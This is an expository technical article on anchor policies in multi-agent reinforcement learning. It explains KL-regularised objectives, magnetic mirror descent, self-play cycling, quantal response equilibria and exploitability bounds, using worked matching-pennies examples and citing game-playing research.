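# Anchor policies in games: how a pull towards prior behaviour shapes what learning agents play

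## What is an anchor policy, and where do anchors come from?

An anchor policy is a reference rule of play for an agent that is learning a game. Training rewards the agent for its winnings and penalizes it more the further its play departs from the reference. A stronger penalty keeps the agent closer to the reference. Researchers have used anchors in programs for chess, Go, poker, Stratego, Diplomacy and simulated driving.

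*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "anchor policy" for its reference, a model of human play. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) calls the anchor a "magnet", and *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "slingshot strategy". People who train language models usually call it a "reference policy".

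### A game with two coins

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a variant of matching pennies as an illustration, and this game is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Two players each show a coin at the same time. If both show heads, player 1 wins 1 from player 2. If both show tails, player 1 wins 2 from player 2. If the coins differ, neither player wins or loses anything. These winnings and losses are called payoffs.

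A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. This game has one situation and two actions, so a single number, the chance of heads, describes a player's whole policy. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability p. Player 1 then earns an average of p from heads and 2(1 − p) from tails. Player 1's best response, the policy that does best against an opponent whose policy is fixed, is to play whichever action has the higher average. At p = 2/3 the averages are equal. Player 2's two actions are likewise equally good when player 1 shows heads with probability 2/3. So when both players show heads with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing policy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and player 1 earns an average of 2/3 per round in it.

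Exploitability measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. If both players toss fair coins, player 1 wins 0.75 on average. Player 1 could raise that to 1 by always showing tails, and player 2 could cut it to 0.5 by always showing heads. Each could gain 0.25, so the exploitability of the pair is 0.5. Exploitability is zero only at an equilibrium. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) adds up the players' gains in this way. Other papers measure how far one player's winnings can fall below the equilibrium value. By that measure, player 1's fair coin has an exploitability of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

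The coin game is zero-sum, so what one player wins the other loses. An equilibrium policy is safe in such a game, because a player 1 who shows heads two times in three averages 2/3 against any opponent. This guarantee disappears in general-sum games, where the players' interests partly agree. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of driving, where drivers have separate destinations but need to share the conventions of the road.

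The difference matters because many agents learn by self-play, playing with or against copies of themselves. In a two-player zero-sum game, sound self-play methods can in principle find an equilibrium without outside help. In games where cooperation matters, self-play agents can settle on conventions that nobody else uses. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give language as the clearest example, because agents that invent their own language will almost certainly not arrive at English.

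### The anchored objective

The penalty needs a measure of how far one policy is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and an anchor τ it is

KL(π, τ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions a and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. From (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9) it comes to 0.51, and in the other direction to 0.37.

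Write Q(a) for the average payoff of action a, given what the other players do. The anchored objective is then

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π, τ),

and λ, the pull strength, fixes the rate of exchange between payoff and closeness to the anchor.

For a single decision with known values this has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities sum to one, and μ is its multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

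Q(a) − λ · ( log( π(a) / τ(a) ) + 1 ) + μ = 0.

Solving for log π(a) leaves log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Hence

π(a) = τ(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

A shorter argument in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the solution, π°, is the only policy that maximises the objective. For any policy π, the objective equals λ · log Z − λ · KL(π, π°). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π = π°.

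In the coin game, suppose player 2 always shows heads, so that player 1's action values are 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Suppose also that player 1's anchor is a habit of showing tails nine times in ten, or (0.1, 0.9). The solution shows heads with probability 0.12 at λ = 5, only slightly above the anchor's 0.1, but with probability 0.45 at λ = 0.5 and 0.9996 at λ = 0.1. The anchor sets the odds of heads at 1 to 9, and the payoff multiplies them by exp(1/λ), which is 1.2, 7.4 and about 22,000 in the three cases. Because λ enters only through the ratio Q/λ, doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ, so a pull strength such as 0.1 can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the payoffs.

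Under this formula, an action has zero probability if and only if the anchor gives it zero probability, however high or low Q(a) is. A uniform anchor cancels out, leaving π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ). When every player follows that rule against the others, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

In a real game, the values change as players respond to each other. If player 2 starts losing, they will stop showing heads, which changes Q. A regularised equilibrium is a set of policies in which each player's policy solves the formula for that player's own anchor, given the other players' policies.

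Some methods use the divergence in the opposite order, KL(τ, π), so the exponential formula no longer holds. In the coin example, the reversed penalty gives heads a probability of 0.12 at λ = 5, much as before, but 0.59 at λ = 0.5 and only 0.91 at λ = 0.1. This order penalises a policy for dropping actions the anchor plays, so the probability of tails shrinks more slowly as λ falls. Cornelisse and colleagues use it for driving, and the standard tree search for chess and Go uses it implicitly. Jacob and colleagues worked with both orders and did not find the exact form critical for their purposes.

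### Where anchors come from

Many anchors come from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the actions in recorded play, and that policy becomes the anchor. For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Maia, a family of existing models, each trained on roughly ten million online games between players of similar rating. For Go, they trained their own model on about 73,000 professional games. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy on logged human driving, froze it, and then trained a new driving policy from scratch with a pull towards the frozen one.

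An anchor can also be a rule of thumb, and the simplest one is uniform play. The divergence of a policy from the uniform policy equals a constant minus the policy's entropy, which is a measure of its randomness. The entropy bonus that many reinforcement-learning programs include to keep play varied is therefore an anchor to uniform play. Uniform play can be defined in more than one way. Ataraxos, the Stratego program in Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, has an anchor that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. If one piece has a single move and another has five, the lone move gets probability 1/2, instead of the 1/6 it would get if all six moves were equally likely. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tried several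 heuristic anchors for a real-time strategy game, saw no improvement over the plain entropy bonus, and kept the bonus.

Rules of thumb can also be written in English. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) gave a language model an instruction such as "Select the same number as Alice" and a description of the current situation, then turned its predictions into a probability for each action. The language model was not a competent player, and one with about six billion parameters failed to identify when to stop in a simple game with five balls. Such mistakes are tolerable in an anchor because the agent also learns from the game's payoffs, which can correct them.

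The remaining source is the learner's own past. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which trains with a fixed anchor until its policy roughly settles, adopts that policy as the next anchor, and repeats. Abe and colleagues reset the anchor to the current policy at fixed intervals. Sources can also be combined, as in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026), where the anchor starts at a hand-picked equilibrium and then follows the learner.

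### What the pull is for

In zero-sum games, researchers first used anchors to stabilise learning. Plain gradient learning tends to circle around an equilibrium without reaching it, and a pull towards a fixed policy damps the circling.

Anchors can also be used to choose between equilibria. In the game with five balls, Alice can see which balls are worth +1 and which −1. Bob is blindfolded, and can pick up a ball or quit. Alice may only say a number from 1 to 5, and after Bob takes a ball, it goes back on the table worth −1. Most people would have Alice name a good ball, and repeat a number to mean "stop". But any other code that the two share perfectly scores just as well, so the score alone doesn't favour the natural one. Hu and Sadigh use an anchor to steer the learning algorithm towards the natural code.

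The third purpose is to keep behaviour recognisable to people. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may drive there backwards or against the oncoming traffic. Avoiding this is largely a matter of choosing the right equilibrium, which isn't the concern in chess because nobody needs a shared convention with an opponent. Jacob and colleagues wanted human-like chess play partly because people find it hard to learn from a program whose moves they cannot follow.

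A designer cannot choose these effects separately. Leal observes that the penalty is normally treated as a "stability leash" but is also a "selection knob". In a game with several equilibria, an anchor added only to stop the circling will also favour one of them, whatever the designer intended.

### Anchors, starting points and trust regions

Two other devices tie a learner to an earlier policy and are easily confused with anchors. One is an initialisation, which is the policy from which training starts. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), an earlier project on the strategy game Generals.io, cloned human players from recorded games and then improved the clone by self-play. Human play supplied the starting policy in that project, whereas the driving work used it only as an anchor.

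A trust region limits how far the policy may move in one update, by penalising distance from the policy of a moment ago. Sokota and colleagues put a trust region and an anchor side by side in one rule. At each step the new policy maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π, τ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t),

where π_t is the current policy and η is the step size. This too has an exact solution: the new policy is proportional to π_t(a) · τ(a)^(λη) · exp(ηQ(a)), all raised to the power 1/(1 + λη).

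The coin example shows how a trust region differs from a lasting anchor. Suppose player 1 starts from the tails habit, player 2 still shows heads every time, and η = 1. The table gives player 1's probability of heads, first with only the trust region (λ = 0) and then with the habit as a lasting anchor at λ = 0.5.

| Updates | Trust region only | Trust region and anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
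| 1 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.44 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.45 |

The trust region slows the policy's departure from the habit but does not prevent it, while the anchor determines where the policy ends up. The middle column reflects an exact relation. With constant values and no anchor, t updates produce the same policy as an anchor at the starting point with λ = 1/(ηt). The starting point therefore acts like an anchor that weakens during training.

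Neural networks in large games do not follow this arithmetic exactly, but they show the same tendency. Bakhtin and colleagues compared Diplomacy agents in training and found that an agent that only started from human play drifted away from it, while one with a fixed human anchor kept predicting human moves well. Starting from human play still had some value, since earlier agents that did so had done better among human-like opponents than agents that started from scratch. In a control experiment on Leal's small games, the equilibrium reached depended on the anchor, not on the policy's starting point.

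Many programs use a trust region without calling it one. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training algorithm, caps the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities for the same purpose. Ataraxos uses both a penalty that pulls it towards its random-piece rule, with a weight that shrinks over training, and a penalty that pulls it towards the policy that collected the latest batch of games.

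Anchors taken from the learner's own past are the hardest to distinguish from trust regions, which also refer to a past policy. The difference is how long the reference stays fixed. In one illustration, Abe and colleagues hold the anchor fixed for 200 updates, long enough for the policy to settle. If they reset it after every update, the policy would always equal its anchor, and the pull would be zero.

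## Why does self-play go in circles, and how does a fixed anchor stop it?

In ordinary matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. Let x and y be the chances that players 1 and 2 show heads, and suppose each player steadily shifts probability towards the side that currently earns more. From x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, player 2 moves towards tails, because player 1 mostly shows heads. That makes tails better for player 1, so x falls. Once x drops below 0.5, player 2 turns back towards heads, and player 1 follows once y rises above 0.5.

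Suppose each player adds up what each action would have earned so far and plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. If the updates are very small, the product x(1 − x) · y(1 − y) never changes, so play follows a closed loop around the equilibrium and never reaches it. One such loop runs from (0.8, 0.5) through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) back to (0.8, 0.5), and exploitability is at least 0.6 everywhere on it. With larger updates, the loop widens every round because each player reacts to the opponent's strategy from before the update.

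### Why only the average converges

This learning rule belongs to a family called follow-the-regularised-leader. A player using a rule from this family chooses the policy that maximises its total payoff so far minus a regulariser, a convex function that keeps the policy from jumping to a single action. The regulariser's weight stays the same while the payoff totals grow, so its influence fades, as a starting point's does, and it does not act as a lasting anchor.

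Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this circling is general in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which every action has positive probability. From almost every starting point, the players' policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The result assumes ordinary rewards, which depend on the actions played and not on the probabilities with which the players chose them.

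The proof treats learning as a continuous-time flow and tracks the differences between each player's payoff totals. These differences change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's policy, so the flow preserves volume. A set of starting points can therefore change shape but cannot shrink onto an equilibrium. A second quantity, which generalises the constant product in matching pennies, stays fixed along each path and keeps the path bounded. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that a bounded, volume-preserving flow must keep returning to its starting region.

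Changing the regulariser does not stop the circling, even if the two players use different ones. If the game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the learners gradually drop the actions that no equilibrium uses, then circle among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found only one case where the policy itself settles, when the game has a single equilibrium with no randomness in it.

The average policy does converge. After one full loop of matching pennies, the difference between player 1's totals for heads and tails is back to its starting value, so the two actions earned the same over the loop. This can happen only if player 2 showed heads half the time on average. More generally, the exploitability of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent learning, even though the current policy becomes no less exploitable.

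Averaging is good enough for a small game, where a program can store a table of probabilities and average it. Neural networks are harder to average, because a network with the mean of two networks' weights does not generally play the mean of their policies. A program can instead keep many old networks and draw one at random for each game, or train a second network to imitate the whole history of play. Both take a lot of memory or computation. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that an earlier method, neural fictitious self-play, kept two datasets of 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game. They looked instead for a way to make the current policy converge.

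### How a penalty breaks the loop

Their argument follows a single number, J, that measures how far the players are from an equilibrium π*. Write S_i(a) for player i's running total for action a. With the exponential rule,

J = Σ_i [ log Σ_a exp S_i(a) − Σ_a π*_i(a) · S_i(a) ].

Because log π_i(a) equals S_i(a) minus the first term in the bracket, J is the sum of the divergences KL(π*_i, π_i) plus a constant. J is therefore smallest when both players play π*.

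As the totals grow, each player's bracket in J changes at a rate equal to what the player earns now minus what π*_i would earn against the current opponent. In a zero-sum game, the two players' current earnings cancel. The remaining terms can be rearranged into what each player's current policy would earn against an equilibrium opponent minus the equilibrium payoff, summed over both players. By the definition of a Nash equilibrium, this sum cannot be positive. If π* is fully mixed, the sum is zero, because every action does equally well against an equilibrium opponent. In that case J stays constant, and the players circle π* at a fixed distance, as measured by J.

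Perolat and colleagues then change the reward. Let τ be the anchor and j the opponent of player i. Player i now receives

r_i(a_i, a_j) − λ · log( π_i(a_i) / τ_i(a_i) ) + λ · log( π_j(a_j) / τ_j(a_j) ).

The first logarithm, averaged over the player's own actions, is KL(π_i, τ_i), so this is the anchored objective with one extra term. That last term adds the other player's penalty to each player's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum. It does not depend on player i's own action, so it does not affect which action player i prefers.

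From here on π* stands for the equilibrium of the changed game, which is the regularised equilibrium. The earlier terms in the rate of change are still zero or negative, but the rewards now depend on the current probabilities, and this contributes something new. An action that the learner plays more often than π* does carries a larger charge than it would at equilibrium, and an action that the learner neglects carries a smaller one. Both errors push the learner towards π*. Averaging the difference over π* gives

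dJ/dt ≤ −λ · Σ_i KL(π*_i, π_i).

J and the sum on the right differ only by a constant, so the distance to π* shrinks at a rate of at least λ times its current value. After time t, at most a fraction exp(−λt) of the initial distance remains.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with a biased version of matching pennies, in which player 1's payoffs are [[1, −1], [−1, 10]]. The rows are player 1's actions and the columns are player 2's. Player 1 is indifferent when player 2 plays the first action with a probability q that satisfies 2q − 1 = 10 − 11q, so q = 11/13, or about 0.85. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1's equilibrium probability is also 11/13. If both players start by playing each action half the time and learn without an anchor, their probabilities of playing the first action swing between about 0.35 and 0.998 forever. With a uniform anchor and λ = 1, the swings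 die out, and player 1 settles at about 0.68 and player 2 at about 0.90. These probabilities differ from the original equilibrium, and a stronger pull moves them further away from it.

The argument extends to games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker, but keeping the rate exp(−λt) requires dividing the penalty in each situation by the probability that the opponent and chance lead to that situation. That probability can be tiny, which makes the divided penalty hard to estimate from sampled games. Perolat and colleagues show that the undivided penalty still gives exponential convergence in two-player zero-sum games, but the guaranteed rate is lower because it depends on how rarely the least likely situation arises.

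### Magnetic mirror descent

A computer learns in discrete updates, and the continuous argument does not establish how large those updates can be. Sokota and colleagues answer this for their update that combines a trust region with an anchor, an algorithm they call magnetic mirror descent. Taking logarithms of its exact solution shows how the two pulls, to the anchor τ and to the current policy π_t, divide the work. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one,

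log π_{t+1}(a) = 1/(1 + λη) · log π_t(a) + λη/(1 + λη) · ( log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ ).

The last bracket is the logarithm of the player's best anchored response to the opponent's current policy, so each update is a weighted average of the old policy and that response. The anchor determines the response, and the step size determines how far the player moves towards it. Without the pull to the old policy, both players would move all the way to their responses at once and might overshoot badly.

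If both players of a two-player zero-sum matrix game update in this way at the same time, and η ≤ λ/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff, then

D_{t+1} ≤ D_t / (1 + ηλ).

Here D_t is the sum of the divergences KL(π*_i, π_i) from the regularised equilibrium to the current policies. Mathematicians call this linear convergence because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line.

The proof relies on strong monotonicity. In a zero-sum matrix game, the pushes from the payoffs keep the distance between any two pairs of policies the same, because the two players' contributions cancel. This is the rotation that causes the circling. The penalty adds a push that always brings the pairs closer, by an amount at least proportional to λ times the divergence between them. Strong monotonicity means that this minimum inward push exists everywhere, and it also implies that the regularised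 equilibrium is unique.

The step-size condition comes from the delay between the players. Write D'_t for the same divergences in the opposite order, from the current policies to the equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues show that

D_{t+1} ≤ D_t + η²L² · D'_{t+1} − ηλ · ( D'_{t+1} + D_{t+1} ).

The η²L² term is the error each player makes by responding to a policy the opponent is already abandoning, and the ηλ term is the inward push. When η ≤ λ/L², the push on D' is at least as large as the error, so both can be dropped. Rearranging what remains gives the theorem.

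A weak pull therefore makes learning slow as well as sensitive to the step size. At the largest permitted step, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 + λ²/L² per update. With payoffs of at most 1, halving the error takes about 70 updates at λ = 0.1 and about 6,900 at λ = 0.01.

For games with several moves, the theorem requires policies to be written as probabilities of whole sequences of a player's own actions. Reinforcement-learning programs more naturally apply the update separately at each decision point. Sokota and colleagues have no convergence proof for that version, so their evidence for it is experimental.

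### Tests in small games

The first experiments tested whether magnetic mirror descent finds the regularised equilibrium when the anchor is uniform. The test games included four payoff matrices taken from positions in a two-player variant of Diplomacy, the largest with 50 actions per player. An exact solver computed the correct answers. Magnetic mirror descent converged at a steady exponential rate, faster for larger λ, and outperformed two existing algorithms with similar guarantees. Steps larger than the theorem allows often worked better, so its limit on step size is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary.

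The other tests used four small games with hidden information. Two were three-card Kuhn poker and 2×2 Abrupt Dark Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a tiny board without seeing each other's stones. In both, the sequence-based version converged to the solver's answer, as the theorem predicts. The other two, six-card Leduc poker and a version of liar's dice, were too large for the solver, so Sokota and colleagues measured how much each player could still gain by changing strategy in the regularised game. That gain also shrank exponentially. The version without a proof converged in all four games too. Its error sometimes rose temporarily, but fell roughly exponentially over long stretches.

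A harder comparison is with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard way to solve poker-like games. CFR records how much better each action would have done at each decision point (its regret), shifts play towards the actions with the most regret, and outputs an average policy. Because CFR approaches an exact Nash equilibrium, Sokota and colleagues either weakened the pull towards the anchor over time or let the anchor trail behind the learner for this test. Both variants matched or beat plain CFR without averaging, though a refined version called CFR+ did best. When the players learned from sampled games instead of exact payoffs, CFR generally did better than the simplest form of magnetic mirror descent. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of about 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, compared with 200,000 for a method based on the earlier continuous-time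 approach.

Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks by self-play on 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex and on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players cannot see each other's marks. They compared magnetic mirror descent with neural fictitious self-play and with PPO, a common algorithm that caps policy changes. Every agent trained with magnetic mirror descent was less exploitable after one million steps than any agent trained with the other two methods was after ten million. PPO did not reliably improve. The games were too large to measure exploitability exactly, so the researchers estimated it by training an opponent against each agent. They ran the other two methods with default settings.

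Those settings may matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) computed exact exploitability in five large games over more than 7,000 training runs. Specialised methods based on CFR, fictitious play or double oracle did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO. PPO and magnetic mirror descent also differ less than their names suggest. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains agents for hidden-information games, follows Rudolph's group in implementing magnetic mirror descent as PPO with an entropy bonus.

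### When the pull is too weak

Matching pennies shows what goes wrong when the anchor is weak relative to the step size η. Suppose both players choose heads with probability close to one half and have a uniform anchor, which is also the equilibrium of this game. Without an anchor, each update rotates the pair of policies around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from it, measured in log-odds, by √(1 + η²). An anchor of strength λ divides that distance by 1 + λη. The players converge only if 1 + λη is larger than √(1 + η²), which for small η and λ means that λ must exceed about half of η.

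The table shows the result for η = 0.1. The last column gives the distance after 100 updates as a multiple of the starting distance.

| Pull strength λ | Factor per update | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0050 | 1.64 |
| 0.02 | 1.0030 | 1.35 |
| 0.05 | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9950 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.9571 | 0.01 |

Since L = 1 here, the theorem requires λ ≥ 0.1, about twice the true threshold. At λ = 0.1 its predicted rate is exactly right, because the KL divergence near an equilibrium varies with the square of the distance, and 0.9950² is 1/1.01. For a λ below the threshold, the players spiral outwards, but the loop eventually stops widening because the pull grows with distance while the payoffs' push is bounded. The players then keep circling, whereas with no anchor they would spiral outwards without limit.

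In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) found the same pattern in Kuhn poker by running magnetic mirror descent with a fixed uniform anchor at a range of pull strengths (λ). Weakening the pull brought play closer to the target equilibrium at first, but exploitability rose sharply once λ fell below about 0.2. In a separate comparison of six small games, learners with a weak fixed anchor failed to converge in four. In two of those four, their final policies were more exploitable than those of a learner with no anchor, although a circling policy's exploitability depends partly on where in the loop training stopped.

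Leal reports that longer training does not stop the circling, which fits the theory, since the players would only complete more circles. Smaller steps should stop it, so 0.2 is better understood as the threshold for that experiment's step size than as a property of Kuhn poker. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull over time in their poker and board games, they also reduced the step size, keeping both proportional to 1/√t.

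The scale of the payoffs also matters, because L is squared in the condition. Leal tested a related method on 180 random matrix games, using an anchor that moves during training. With the step size fixed at 1, the method circled in about half of the games, mostly those where payoffs varied widely. Dividing the step size by the range of payoffs made it converge in every game. In larger games, a designer may have to find a safe combination of settings by trial and error. Perolat and colleagues got their best result with neural networks in Leduc poker by reducing λ from 1 to 0.05, and they warn that training can diverge at lower values.

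### Convergence without an anchor

Other methods stop the circling by correcting the delay directly. In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, calculates the payoffs there, then uses them to take the real step from the original position. Optimistic methods approximate this without a trial step by counting the latest payoffs twice, as a forecast of the next ones. In matching pennies with η = 0.1, extragradient shrinks small deviations by a factor of 0.995 per update, the same as an anchor with λ = 0.1. Extragradient needs two payoff evaluations per update, compared with one for magnetic mirror descent, but it converges to the Nash equilibrium itself.

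*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known convergence rates for these methods. After T updates, the basic extragradient and optimistic gradient methods have an error of order 1/√T, and accelerated versions reduce this to 1/T. The average policy of the optimistic exponential rule does well, but its current policy can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in two-player zero-sum games. Some algorithms combine optimism with anchoring, including the two that magnetic mirror descent beat on the Diplomacy matrices.

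Cai and colleagues give another way to turn any method whose average converges into one whose current policy converges. Each player runs the original method privately but plays the running average of its outputs. The private method requires the payoffs the player would have faced if everyone had played their private policies. Because payoffs in these games are linear in the opponents' policies, a player can recover them by multiplying the payoffs observed in round t by t and subtracting the sum of the payoffs recovered in earlier rounds. Applied to the optimistic exponential rule, this gives an error proportional to log(d)/T, where d is the number of actions. The construction requires every player to follow it, and it still computes an average policy in every round, which remains difficult with neural networks.

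## How far from equilibrium does a fixed anchor hold play?

Learning with a fixed anchor converges to a regularised equilibrium, where no player can raise its anchored objective by changing only its own policy. A player may still be able to raise its payoff in the original game this way, and the amount it could gain measures how far the anchor holds play from a Nash equilibrium.

The gain is zero when the anchors form a Nash equilibrium. Leaving such an anchor adds a penalty and cannot raise the payoff, so the anchors are also a regularised equilibrium at every λ. Uniform anchors therefore do no harm in ordinary matching pennies, where both players choose heads half the time in equilibrium, but in the biased version they pulled both players away from equilibrium.

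### Quantal response equilibrium

A uniform anchor acts as an entropy bonus, and the anchored solution reduces to π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ). In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, the economists McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) arrived at the same formula by modelling players who judge payoffs with random errors, choose whatever looks best, and assume that the others do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of policies that reproduces itself when everyone responds to it this way. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) of scale λ, the choice probabilities take the exponential form above. The pull strength λ therefore corresponds to the typical size of a player's errors. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as the errors shrink to zero, these equilibria approach some, but not all, Nash equilibria.

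In a game with several moves, the exponential rule has two versions. The first treats each complete plan, which fixes the player's choice in every situation, as a single action. The second applies the rule separately at each decision, as if a different agent made each one. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) introduced the second version, called the agent quantal response equilibrium.

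A small example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose a player chooses among A, B and C, which are all worth the same. If all three are offered at once, the player picks each with probability 1/3. If the player instead chooses first between A and "not A", and then between B and C, the per-decision rule gives A a probability of 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each. The whole-plan rule still gives each 1/3, as long as plans that differ only in a choice the player never reaches count as one plan. The player can also apply the whole-plan rule one decision at a time, if the value of each action includes λ times the entropy of the choices that follow it. The choice between B and C then adds λ log 2 to the value of "not A", which doubles the odds of "not A" and brings each option back to 1/3.

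The invariance principle in game theory holds that equivalent descriptions of a game should lead to the same play. The agent version systematically violates this principle. The Stratego program Ataraxos uses uniform play in this per-decision sense, with an anchor that picks a piece first and then a move. Sokota and colleagues point out that the sequence-based version of magnetic mirror descent finds the whole-plan equilibrium, while the per-decision version can only converge to an agent equilibrium.

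Neither kind needs to be harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium. In *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018) found whole-plan equilibria by minimising regret at each decision. In a four-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, their method needed far fewer iterations than CFR+ needed for a Nash equilibrium. In a version of Leduc poker, the two were comparable.

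### Two bounds

Two limits on the effect of an anchor follow from the definition. Hold the other players' policies fixed, and write u for a player's average payoff in the original game. Let π be that player's policy at the regularised equilibrium, and let π′ be any alternative. Because π maximises the anchored objective,

u(π′) − λ · KL(π′, τ) ≤ u(π) − λ · KL(π, τ).

For the first bound, drop the last term, which can only lower the right-hand side. This leaves

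u(π′) − u(π) ≤ λ · KL(π′, τ).

A player can always achieve the largest gain from deviating by switching to a single action a. The divergence of that policy from the anchor τ is log(1/τ(a)), so no player can gain more than **λ · log(1/τ_min)** by deviating, where τ_min is the smallest probability in that player's anchor.

For the second bound, let π′ be the anchor τ. Its penalty is zero, so λ · KL(π, τ) ≤ u(π) − u(τ). Two average payoffs differ by at most the payoff range D, so **KL(π, τ) ≤ D/λ**.

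Both bounds hold for any number of players and any mixture of shared and opposed interests. With a uniform anchor over ten actions and λ = 0.1, the first bound limits a player's gain to 0.23. If the anchor gives some action a probability of one in a million, the limit rises to 1.38, and if it gives an action zero probability, there is no limit.

Whatever λ is, a gain cannot exceed D and KL(π, τ) cannot exceed log(1/τ_min). The first bound therefore restricts play only when λ is below D/log(1/τ_min), and the second only when λ is above that value.

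In a sequential game, the first bound applies at each decision and the limits add up, so a small pull at each move can leave a weak guarantee for the whole game. For a player who makes 40 decisions with 30 options each, a uniform anchor at λ = 0.01 gives a total limit of 40 × 0.01 × log 30, or 1.36. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, that is more than the difference between a win and a draw.

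Jacob and colleagues proved versions of both bounds for the average policy that their learning algorithm, piKL-hedge, produces. Their Theorem 1 states that after T rounds

KL(average policy, τ) ≤ (D + R_T/T)/λ.

Here R_T is the player's regret, the amount by which its total anchored payoff fell short of that of the best fixed policy. Regret grows only in proportion to log T, so regret per round tends to zero and the second bound remains. The theorem states that the divergence tends to D/λ, but the proof shows only that it cannot end up above D/λ.

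Theorem 2 applies the first bound to the limit of the average policies. It covers only two-player zero-sum games, because the proof relies on the averages reaching a regularised equilibrium. Jacob and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three fields and try to win the most fields. As λ grew, play moved towards a uniform anchor and became more exploitable. There are 66 ways to divide the coins, so the theorem limits each player's possible gain from deviating to 4.2λ.

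### A habit in matching pennies

The bounds are worst cases, and a worked example shows what they leave out. In ordinary matching pennies, let the row player win 1 on a match and lose 1 otherwise. The row player's anchor shows heads with probability 0.8, and the column player's anchor is a fair coin. If x and y are their probabilities of heads, the regularised equilibrium satisfies

log( x/(1 − x) ) = log 4 + (4y − 2)/λ,

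log( y/(1 − y) ) = (2 − 4x)/λ.

The table gives the numerical solution, with the amount each player could gain in the original game by changing policy alone.

| λ | Row player's heads | Column player's heads | Row player's possible gain | Column player's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.470 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.334 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.362 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
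| 0.1 | 0.503 | 0.466 | 0.069 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.50003 | 0.497 | 0.007 | 0.00007 |

At λ = 0.1, the first bound allows gains of up to 0.16 for the row player and 0.069 for the column player, so the actual gains are well below both limits.

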